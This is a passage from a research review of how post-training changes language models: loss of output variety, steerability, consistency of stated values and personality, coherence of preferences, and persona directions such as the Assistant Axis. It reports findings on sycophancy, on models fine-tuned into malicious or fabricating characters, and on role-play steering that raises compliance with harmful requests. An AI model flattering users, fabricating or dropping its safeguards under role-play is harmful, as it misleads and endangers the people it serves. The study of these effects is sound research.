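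The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they also improved much less than Instruct. They solved between 50% and 61% of the grade-school problems at the first attempt, close to the base model's rate, while Instruct solved 80%. A judge model rated their stories above the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept their variety mainly because training changed them little. The type of reward also made some difference. The variant rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

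### Lost errors and lost good answers

Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, to distinguish variety lost by removing mistakes from variety lost among good answers. If training removed only errors, the distance among correct answers should stay the same. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. Its last column divides the drop in distance among correct answers by the drop among all answers.

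| Task | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Share of the fall found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
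| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

In their own summary, Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares: 83% for instructions with constraints, 57 to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. They give 38% for MBPP, which doesn't match the distances they report. A separate comparison of program structure also suggests that variety on MBPP fell substantially. The average difference between correct programs was 0.93 in the base model, 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

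The method is least reliable where the base model rarely succeeds. The calculation for correct answers includes a problem only if a model solved it at least twice, so the base model's HumanEval figure comes from a few problems, probably the easier ones. Elsewhere, most of the measured narrowing was among correct answers.

This narrowing can reduce the benefit of sampling several answers, even for problems with one right answer. Developers often take a majority vote among the samples, which helps only if they don't all share the same mistake. On grade-school problems, voting raised the base model's score from 56% to 80% and Think's from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think that answered without reasoning both scored about 49% on a single attempt. Voting added 15 points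 for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think version, whose correct answers were half as varied.

### Answering without visible reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's reasoning had narrowed its answers by steering every attempt towards the same conclusion. They inserted an empty reasoning block, so that the model had to answer without reasoning first. They report that variety did not return and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, not in the format.

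On most tasks, removing reasoning did not make outputs more varied. On grade-school mathematics, semantic distance stayed at about 0.05 while accuracy fell by 18 points. On HumanEval, distance fell from 0.117 to 0.060 and accuracy fell by 32 points. Summarisation was an exception. Without reasoning, the distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The distance between summaries also more than doubled for one of the two sets of news articles.

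Quality fell at the same time. A judge model preferred 38% of Think's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries when Think reasoned first, but only 12.5% when it didn't. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from bad summaries. The models had also learned to reason before answering, so an empty reasoning block is unfamiliar to them. For summaries, at least, the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the format.

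### Default answers and answers on request

A model that usually gives one view may still be able to give others when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured both the default view and this ability, which they call steerability. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each representing one end of a cultural dimension such as collectivism versus individualism. For each of six dimensions, they trained separate copies of a model towards each end. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

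After a small fraction of the first SFT epoch, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt described it and told them to follow it. This decline occurred with all three methods and extended to topics absent from training. For DPO and RLHF, it was larger when the KL penalty was weaker. Free-form answers changed more slowly, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

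Dierking and colleagues then asked the models only to identify which action matched a described view. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually failed this recognition test too, so outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Training Llama 3.1 further on recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained default. The recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so part of this recovery may be transfer between nearly identical tasks.

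The experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but Dierking and colleagues say they did not design it to represent released models, whose developers train for many goals at once. Before the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training and was still highly steerable towards both sides. A narrow default is therefore weak evidence that a released model has lost the ability to express other views.

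### Outputs that vary too much

Comparing a model with its base model shows how much its variety changed, but not how much variety it should have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses people as the standard. It measures the probability that two independent answers match, then divides the model's figure by the human figure. The model varies too little if this ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1. For example, if people split evenly between two options, two of their answers match half the time. If a model splits 95 to 5, two of its answers match 90.5% of the time, so the ratio is 1.81.

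The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On three large opinion surveys, each model answered as a member of a stated demographic group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model was close to the human level. On programming problems, the Gemma models' programs varied less than people's, and the Qwen models' programs varied more.

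Some of the excess variety in the model's code may come from errors. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the model's programs only had to be readable as Python. Including failed attempts tends to make a set more varied, as the base model's wrong answers did in the Olmo 3 study.

SFT on enough human data moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below. After about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median was within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Smaller amounts could move a ratio further from 1, and the smaller Qwen model's ratio on one US survey rose to 2.22 before it fell back. The study does not test the base versions of these models, so it can't show which stage made them too narrow or too varied. It does show that SFT does not inherently narrow a model's outputs when the examples come from a varied population.

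### Variety among good answers

Some researchers argue that the loss is overstated because a base model's variety includes so much unusable text. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the 108 programming tasks specified the inputs but left the program's purpose open. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on any test input.

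The preference-trained models produced more distinct valid programs than the base or SFT models because they wrote many more valid programs, although those programs were less varied. Suppose a base model and a trained model each write 100 programs. Of the base model's programs, 20 run, and each behaves differently. Of the trained model's, 80 run, and they show 40 different behaviours. The trained model's valid programs are half as varied, but they include twice as many distinct ones. This advantage depends on a fixed number of attempts. If sampling and testing take little compute, a developer could draw several hundred programs from the base model and discard the failures.

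Shypula and colleagues report a similar advantage for stories, but it comes partly from their measure, which rewards quality as well as variety. For each pair of stories, GPT-4.1 mini rates the quality of each story and the similarity between them from 0 to 1. The score is the product of the two quality ratings and 1 minus the similarity. Two base-model stories each rated 0.4 for quality, with a similarity of 0.4, score 0.096. Two trained-model stories each rated 0.8 for quality, with a similarity of 0.7, score 0.192. The second pair scores twice as high even though its stories are more alike.

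With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, stories from the finished Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of modes fell from 6.9 to 2.6. This is a clear improvement for a reader who wants one story. The preference stage contributed little to the gain, since Instruct already won 93% of comparisons after SFT. The later stages added 4 points and removed another 13 points of the base model's variety. The judge is a post-trained model and may favour familiar prose, and Karouzos and colleagues treat its judgments as supplementary evidence.

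A comparison of single stories also cannot detect repetition across users, and a set of good answers that is large enough for each user can still be too small for a population. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which found highly similar outputs across a wide range of post-trained model families and sizes. If models from different developers give similar answers, switching between them will not restore much variety. Many developers train on answers from the same few models, which could be one reason for the similarity. Shypula and colleagues cite an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote less varied essays with help from an RLHF-trained model than with help from a base model.

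### Separating the data from the method

Variety can collapse without preference optimisation. It did in text-davinci-002 after SFT on selected outputs, and SFT accounted for nearly all of the variety that Olmo 3 Think lost. Preference optimisation can still remove a good deal of variety if SFT has left some, as happened in Olmo 3 Instruct and in the summarisation models that Kirk and colleagues trained. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum is consistent with both cases, because it describes only the change from the starting model.

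The Olmo 3 comparison supports only the claim that the stage at which variety is lost is associated with the composition of the data as well as the preference method. It doesn't identify which property of the data matters, because the Think and Instruct SFT data differ in the number of source models, the presence of reasoning and the mix of tasks, and the two sets of preference pairs are not identical. Both models ended with about a third of the base model's variety, which Karouzos and colleagues take as a sign that data affects when variety is lost more than how much remains. Two related models of one size are too few to establish that variety generally settles at this level. A stronger test would train copies of one base model on SFT datasets that differ only in their number of sources, then give every copy the same preference pairs.

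## Consistency of values and self-descriptions in base and post-trained models

If a model's answers vary less, it may have developed a single character. To test this, researchers repeatedly ask a model about its traits and values in different forms, then check whether its answers agree with each other and with its behaviour. Several of the best-known studies did not test base models, so they cannot show whether post-training made a model more consistent.

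### Answers to personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two psychological questionnaires to six base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and to the instruction-tuned version of each. One questionnaire covers the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other covers self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Each model rated its agreement with every statement from 1 to 5, three times for each combination of three temperatures and three opening instructions, which gave 27 ratings per statement.

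The instruction-tuned models gave steadier ratings. The paper's introduction reports that variability fell by 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation. Elsewhere the paper reports falls of 60 to 66% in median absolute deviation, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The difference was statistically significant for all six traits except agreeableness, the one most closely related to sycophancy.

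Traits in the instruction-tuned models were also related to one another more as they are in people, who tend to report better self-regulation if they are conscientious and worse if they are neurotic. Self-regulation was significantly related to all five traits in these models, mostly in the directions psychologists find in humans, but only to conscientiousness and agreeableness in the base models.

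Instruction-tuned models also had higher average self-ratings for openness and agreeableness and lower ones for neuroticism, all flattering changes. A general tendency to endorse whatever sounds good would raise the scores for favourable traits together and lower neuroticism, so it could produce a human-looking profile even if no separate disposition lay behind each score.

### Self-description and behaviour

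Han and colleagues then tested whether these self-descriptions predict behaviour. They used the six small instruction-tuned models and six larger ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card took points away and ended the game. Other tasks measured stereotyping, overconfidence, the stability of stated confidence, and sycophancy.

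Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from human studies, compared with 50% by chance. When Han and colleagues counted all links, significant or not, the share in the expected direction was higher for some large models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the last figure was clearly above chance.

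The sycophancy task measured deference on matters of judgment, using moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. The model first answered yes or no, then received the same dilemma preceded by an opposing opinion from the user. The score was the share of answers that changed to match the user's opinion. In people, agreeableness is associated with conformity, but across all 12 models, self-rated agreeableness had no significant relationship with sycophancy. Higher agreeableness was associated with more sycophancy among the larger models and less among the smaller ones.

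Prompting a model to be agreeable changed its self-reports far more than its behavior. Han and colleagues used statistical models to predict from a model's scores whether its prompt had included an agreeable persona. In the paper's main example, an increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds of an agreeable persona by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, which was not significant. Across three ways of writing the persona prompt, the effect on sycophancy ranged from slightly negative to weakly positive and was significant in at least one case. A persona with strong self-regulation had no significant effect on the card game under any of the three.

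These results show a gap between self-description and behaviour in post-trained models. Han and colleagues attribute it to alignment methods such as RLHF, which they say refine language without grounding it in behaviour. But they did not test any base models on the behavioural tasks, so the gap may have been just as wide before post-training.

The statistical method may also exaggerate the gap. For the results on individual models, the researchers fitted a separate regression to each model, which in effect tests whether it takes fewer risks in the runs where it rates its self-control higher. Post-training makes self-ratings more stable, which leaves little variation to predict from and makes such links harder to detect. Psychologists studying people compare different individuals, and the equivalent here would be to compare many more than 12 models.

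### Values in short choices and long answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked whether the values implied by a model's quick decisions match those it prioritizes in a long answer. They tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B.

The quick decisions came from a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure expresses values such as honesty and courage, while silence expresses privacy and independence. Nair and Wang treated each decision as a match between two teams of values and rated 301 values with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team games. Values that were often on the winning side ended with high ratings.

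For the long answers, the model had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that expressed its most important values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared. The researchers then correlated these scores with the ratings from the quick decisions.

The correlations were very weak in the base models and improved modestly overall after post-training, but they were still low. Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B remained among the least consistent. Nair and Wang suggest that Mistral may have done poorly because it had only SFT, but OLMo had DPO and also did poorly. Five model families with different data and methods are too few to isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

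Post-training made the order of values more consistent across ten long answers in the same format, sampled at a temperature of 0.9. But on 63 questions about public issues such as crime and automation, it did not reliably improve agreement between answers with different numbers of arguments.

Noise explains some of the mismatch between quick decisions and long answers. A ranking that changes from one sample to the next cannot closely match any other ranking, and Nair and Wang suggest this may explain OLMo's low correlation. The two measures also capture somewhat different things, since a value can make a good opening argument without deciding the outcome.

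### Rewording the question

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare models' answers to paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into four languages. Models were fairly consistent overall, but base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. Base models were about equally consistent on every topic, while fine-tuned models were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights, as were the 165 people in the study.

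This is limited support for the hypothesis that post-training makes a model less coherent, because a model whose answers depend little on a question's content will also answer paraphrases of that question alike. Consistency may also vary across topics because a model treats contested topics as contested.

Recent work on reworded prompts mostly concerns factual questions or SFT, and the results conflict. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the prompt than their base models on ARC, a set of school science questions. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that standard instruction tuning often made models more sensitive than their base versions to spelling errors, rewordings and format changes, and did so for Llama 3 8B with every training dataset.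 *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) adds that low sensitivity in a tuned model does not by itself show how tuning changed it, and measures the same model before and after SFT on a specific task.

There is even less evidence on the preference stage. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained SFT models further on two public preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They used DPO, its variant SimPO, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. This barely changed the models' positions on issues such as abortion. But a model can keep the same overall mix of positions and still contradict itself when a question is reworded.

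*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) follows models through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but it measures their sensitivity to features of a supplied text, such as how many words the text shares with the question, rather than their values. SFT had the same effect on all four models in one comparison, while DPO's effect depended on how the preferred answers in its data differed from the rejected ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five post-training sequences but does not score the base models. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether preference optimisation makes a model's values more or less consistent across wordings.

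### The case for coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of coherence. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which state of the world the model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled the answers repeatedly. They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical scores, that could account for all the choices.

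Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for noisy choices. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the scaled difference into a probability. If x's average is higher by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

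In larger models, these utilities more accurately predicted choices that weren't used to fit them. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between every pair. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

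Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge with scale. However, they list only chat models, and the larger ones may also have had better post-training. They suspect that larger models have similar utilities because they share pretraining data, but they would need base models to test this.

### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the preferences models express depend heavily on the form of the question. They asked five post-trained models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the text of an option, often changed the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. In another test, models judged pairs of cover letters rewritten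 to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues had found high correlations between the utilities they measured in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini using different languages, wordings and labels. The two findings are compatible because the outcomes on their list range from a free kayak to an asteroid impact, so the overall ranking can stay nearly the same while many close decisions flip. Survey questions about opinions involve more close decisions.

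The disagreement is sharpest over the value of human lives. According to the utilities Mazeika and colleagues fitted, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, the model chose "No preference" for every pair.

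Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a clear preference often pick the same letter whichever option it labels, so they averaged over both orders of the options to count this habit as indifference. Any ranking that remains cannot come from a bias toward one letter. But if a ranking disappears when the model is allowed to decline to choose, it is weak evidence of how the model would treat people when it isn't forced to rank them.

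### Ladders of improving options

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an option gets better. It took outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering* and varied one property of each to make a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable.

In a ladder about a generator, for example, the generator's quality rises from poor to excellent. If a model prefers a good generator to an average one, and an average one to a kayak, it should also prefer the good generator to the kayak. If it chooses the kayak instead, its preferences form a cycle and are therefore intransitive.

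Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven steps of a ladder won against one statement. A curve passed only if the win rate never fell from one step to the next.

| Model | Curves passed without reasoning | Curves passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
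| GLM-4.5, post-trained | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.0% | not available |
| GLM-4.5, base | 10.1% | not tested |

When the post-trained models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures did not arise from misunderstanding the ladders. Size did not predict coherence, since GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version, and Llama 3.1 8B roughly matched GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but lowered the score of GLM-4.5.

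A failed curve is a much milder fault than a cycle. If the average generator beats the kayak in 80% of trials and the good one beats it in 70%, the curve fails, but the model still prefers both generators to the kayak. The high failure rates are therefore consistent with the finding that fewer than 1% of triples form cycles. They show that a model's preferences can contain few cycles and still change erratically when an option improves slightly.

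The test can also be too lenient. A model that always chooses the generator, no matter how poor it is, passes with seven win rates of 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were nearly flat, and only about 60% of its individual curves had a significant trend. It also wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

### Sharper answers or stable values

The ladder study includes one base model, GLM-4.5, whose choices followed the ladders closely even before post-training. A curve that never falls fitted its win rates as well as it fitted those of the post-trained version (R² of 0.964 before post-training and 0.957 after), and 87% of the base model's curves had a significant upward trend. The rise in the share of curves passed, from 10.1% to 79.5%, may therefore overstate the effect of post-training.

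The difference may lie mostly in how sharply the models choose. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model on its probabilities, but scored the other models on answers given at a temperature of 0, which selects the most likely option. Suppose four successive steps have a 55%, 58%, 57% and 62% chance of winning. Scored on probabilities, these preferences fail the test because of the drop from 58% to 57%. At a temperature of 0, every step wins every time, so the same preferences pass.

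Post-training makes models firmer and their outputs less varied, so sharper distributions could also explain the steadier questionnaire answers. Suppose a base model gives the ratings 1 to 5 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%. Raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 1%, 11%, 57%, 27% and 4%. The standard deviation falls by 40%, roughly the reduction that Han and colleagues report, while the average rating only moves from 3.15 to 3.22 and the model acquires no new trait. This sharpening does not easily explain the large shifts in openness and neuroticism, which suggest that post-training also changed the content of the self-description.

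Sharpening can make a model's answers differ more between wordings of a question, even as it makes the answer to each wording steadier. If the probability of yes is 55% under one wording and 45% under another, raising the probabilities to the tenth power and renormalizing changes these to about 88% and 12%. This could be why Moore and colleagues found fine-tuned models less consistent on contested topics, where the probabilities of yes and no may start close together. The questionnaire study pools variation across runs, temperatures and opening instructions, so we can't tell from its headline figures whether the instructions came to matter less.

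To make the test fair, researchers could first remove the difference in sharpness by adjusting the sampling temperature until the base and post-trained models varied equally across repeated answers to one prompt. They could then compare how much the models' answers changed with wording and format. If the post-trained model's advantage disappeared, sharpening would be enough to explain it. Han and colleagues used the same three temperatures for both groups, and Nair and Wang sampled both at 0.9, so neither study made this adjustment.

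If the advantage remained, the next step would be to estimate each model's values from forced choices and use them to predict its long answers, its choices on unseen ladders and its decisions in tasks with consequences. Accurate predictions across these settings would suggest that the model has stable values rather than a habit of answering one kind of question firmly.

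## Measurements of persona inside the network

Questionnaires measure only what a model writes, but with open models, researchers can also record the internal activity behind an answer and compare it with the activity when the model plays a known character. They can use this comparison as a scale to track a persona through training and over a conversation.

### Activations, directions and steering

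A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Averaging the lists for all the tokens in an answer gives one list for the whole answer, which can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

To find a direction for a trait in this space, researchers take the average activations of answers that show the trait and subtract the average of answers that don't. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and malicious answers averaged (5, 2) while kind ones averaged (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the direction for malice runs along the first number. A new answer at (4, 7) has a projection of 4 on this direction, which is closer to the malicious average of 5 than to the kind average of 1. Its second number doesn't affect the projection.

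Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it generates text. If adding a direction associated with malice makes the text more malicious, the direction influences that trait rather than only correlating with it.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) turned these steps into a standard procedure in *Persona Vectors*. They use system prompts, the instructions placed before a conversation, to tell a model either to show a trait or to avoid it. A second model grades the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers keep the answers that clearly follow the instruction and subtract one group's average activations from the other's.

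The resulting directions can help predict how training data will change a model. If the answers in a dataset lie further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts, training on them should make the model more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues used a similar idea to score SFT and preference data. Researchers can also measure how far a model has moved along a direction after training. Chen and colleagues found that this movement reveals changes in behaviour, including unexpected ones.

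These changes can extend well beyond the subject of the training data. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistants on answers written in a malicious, sycophantic or fabricating character. Each dataset covered a single field, such as health or car maintenance, but the trained character also appeared in answers about other fields. They used only SFT, so the result doesn't show whether preference optimisation has the same effect.

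A direction may not measure everything its name suggests. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that a direction for impoliteness ranks a contemptuous answer above one without contempt 98% of the time. But the direction for sycophancy separates answers that mainly push back against the user from answers with no pushback only 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A model could therefore stop challenging its users without moving much along this direction.

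The procedure can also miss a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method fails to extract some directions, but that borrowing a direction from a related fine-tuned model can recover them. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the trait.

### Trait directions before post-training

If post-training created a character from nothing, base models should lack these directions. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Base models are not trained to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex as malicious or kind, for example, and had the model continue a sentence about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. They extracted directions for malice, sycophancy, impoliteness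 and humour, then steered each checkpoint with its own directions.

Some later papers date the result to early pretraining and others to early mid-training. The paper's own tables support early pretraining. Directions for malice, sycophancy and impoliteness first worked after 12.6 billion of about 6.08 trillion tokens (roughly 0.2%), while the paper's mid-training group starts at 5 trillion. The direction for humour had a small but significant effect at 29 billion tokens but did not work consistently until about 3 trillion.

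The directions may have formed even earlier, but the method could not test for this because the first two checkpoints could not write coherent and expressive enough text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found similar directions in a second model, Apertus 8B, but its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, too late to confirm how early the directions form.

The researchers conclude that directions from early pretraining still steer the finished assistant, but their evidence is much stronger for directions from late pretraining. The malice direction taken after 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining raised the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model's malice score by only 0.09 points out of 100, while the one from the end of pretraining raised it by 11.3. The sycophancy directions from the same two stages raised its sycophancy score by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Impoliteness directions had a significant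 effect on the finished model only if they came from about 3 trillion tokens or later.

The earliest directions also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. That is still more similar than two random directions would be, since in so large a space their similarity would be near zero. Pretraining therefore produces a rough version of each direction early and continues to change it substantially.

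The table gives the increase in each trait's score, out of 100, when Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered a checkpoint with its own direction.

| Trait | End of pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Impoliteness | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Humour | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

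They interpret the declines after SFT as evidence that post-training suppresses these traits mainly at the DPO stage. However, the declines follow increases that they attribute to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models. Steering towards malice and sycophancy still had at least as much effect after DPO as at the end of pretraining, and impoliteness became easier to induce at the DPO stage.

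Steering also measures how much an intervention changes a model's behaviour, which may differ from how the model behaves without it. Yang et al. and Blank et al. both found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO, even though the effect of steering towards sycophancy fell from 41.5 to 26.1 points.

### From single traits to the Assistant Axis

An assistant persona combines many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped whole characters in three post-trained models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, it answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. It also answered the same questions 1,200 times as its normal self.

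A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, leaving out any group with fewer than ten answers. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Explaining 70% of the variation between roles took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. On a sample of real chat prompts, these components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

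The first component was very similar in all three models, while later components varied more. Bards, ghosts and other dramatic or fantastical characters were at one end of the first component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The normal assistant was 3% of the way in from the consultants' end of the range, but nearer the middle on the other components.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activations of the normal assistant minus the average for all fully played roles. A high projection on the axis could therefore simply mean that the model isn't playing a role. The axis is similar to the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer, and this gives it some independent support because the component analysis did not include the normal assistant. But that analysis did include partial role-play, in which the model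 still called itself an AI, so the first component may partly separate answers that keep this identity from answers that drop it.

Steering had the expected effects. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models away from the assistant end, the models more often gave up their identity as an AI for an assigned role. Qwen normally named Alibaba as its creator even when playing an economist, but when steered, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that relied on role-play.

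*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast between assistant and role-play, but only as a measuring scale, not as the single true direction of the assistant persona. It reports that the contrast may depend partly on the same mechanisms that separate assistant answers from stories. If so, a low position on the scale could indicate a general shift towards fiction without showing which character has replaced the assistant.

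### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that pretraining produces much of this structure. They first ran the base version of Gemma on answers written by the finished version. The first components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93, and each role's vector was almost identical in both (similarity above 0.99). Because the base model was only reading the finished model's text, this test shows that it represents the differences between these characters, but not that it would produce them itself.

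In the other test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end made the base models write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. When they completed a self-description, they more often used words such as "friendly" and "kind".

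Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant persona gets much of its character from helpful human types in the pretraining data, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. Together with the early trait directions in Olmo 3, this is good evidence that preference optimisation does not create the persona from scratch, and some support for theories that post-training selects a character the base model can already simulate.

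### Drift during simulated conversations

To test whether models stay near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues used other AI models to play the user. They wrote five user profiles for each of four domains, which were coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each profile had 20 topics, giving 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the set with three different models as the user and gave the assistant no system prompt.

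In coding and writing conversations, the assistants moved only slightly and stayed within their normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, their average position moved much further towards the other end of the axis. This happened in all three assistants, whichever model played the user.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the user's latest message predicts the position of the assistant's next answer. They converted about 15,000 messages into vectors that represent their meaning and fitted a regression for each assistant. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous answer. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the assistant near its usual position. Disclosures of emotional distress, demands for an account of the model's inner experience and requests for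 a particular literary voice moved it away.

Lu and colleagues' assistants drifted less in coding conversations than in therapy-like ones, so length alone does not explain the drift. They also had no system prompt, which separates these results from the common account of persona drift as gradual decay. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises work supporting that account, in which an assigned character fades because the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows, with significant drift within eight rounds.

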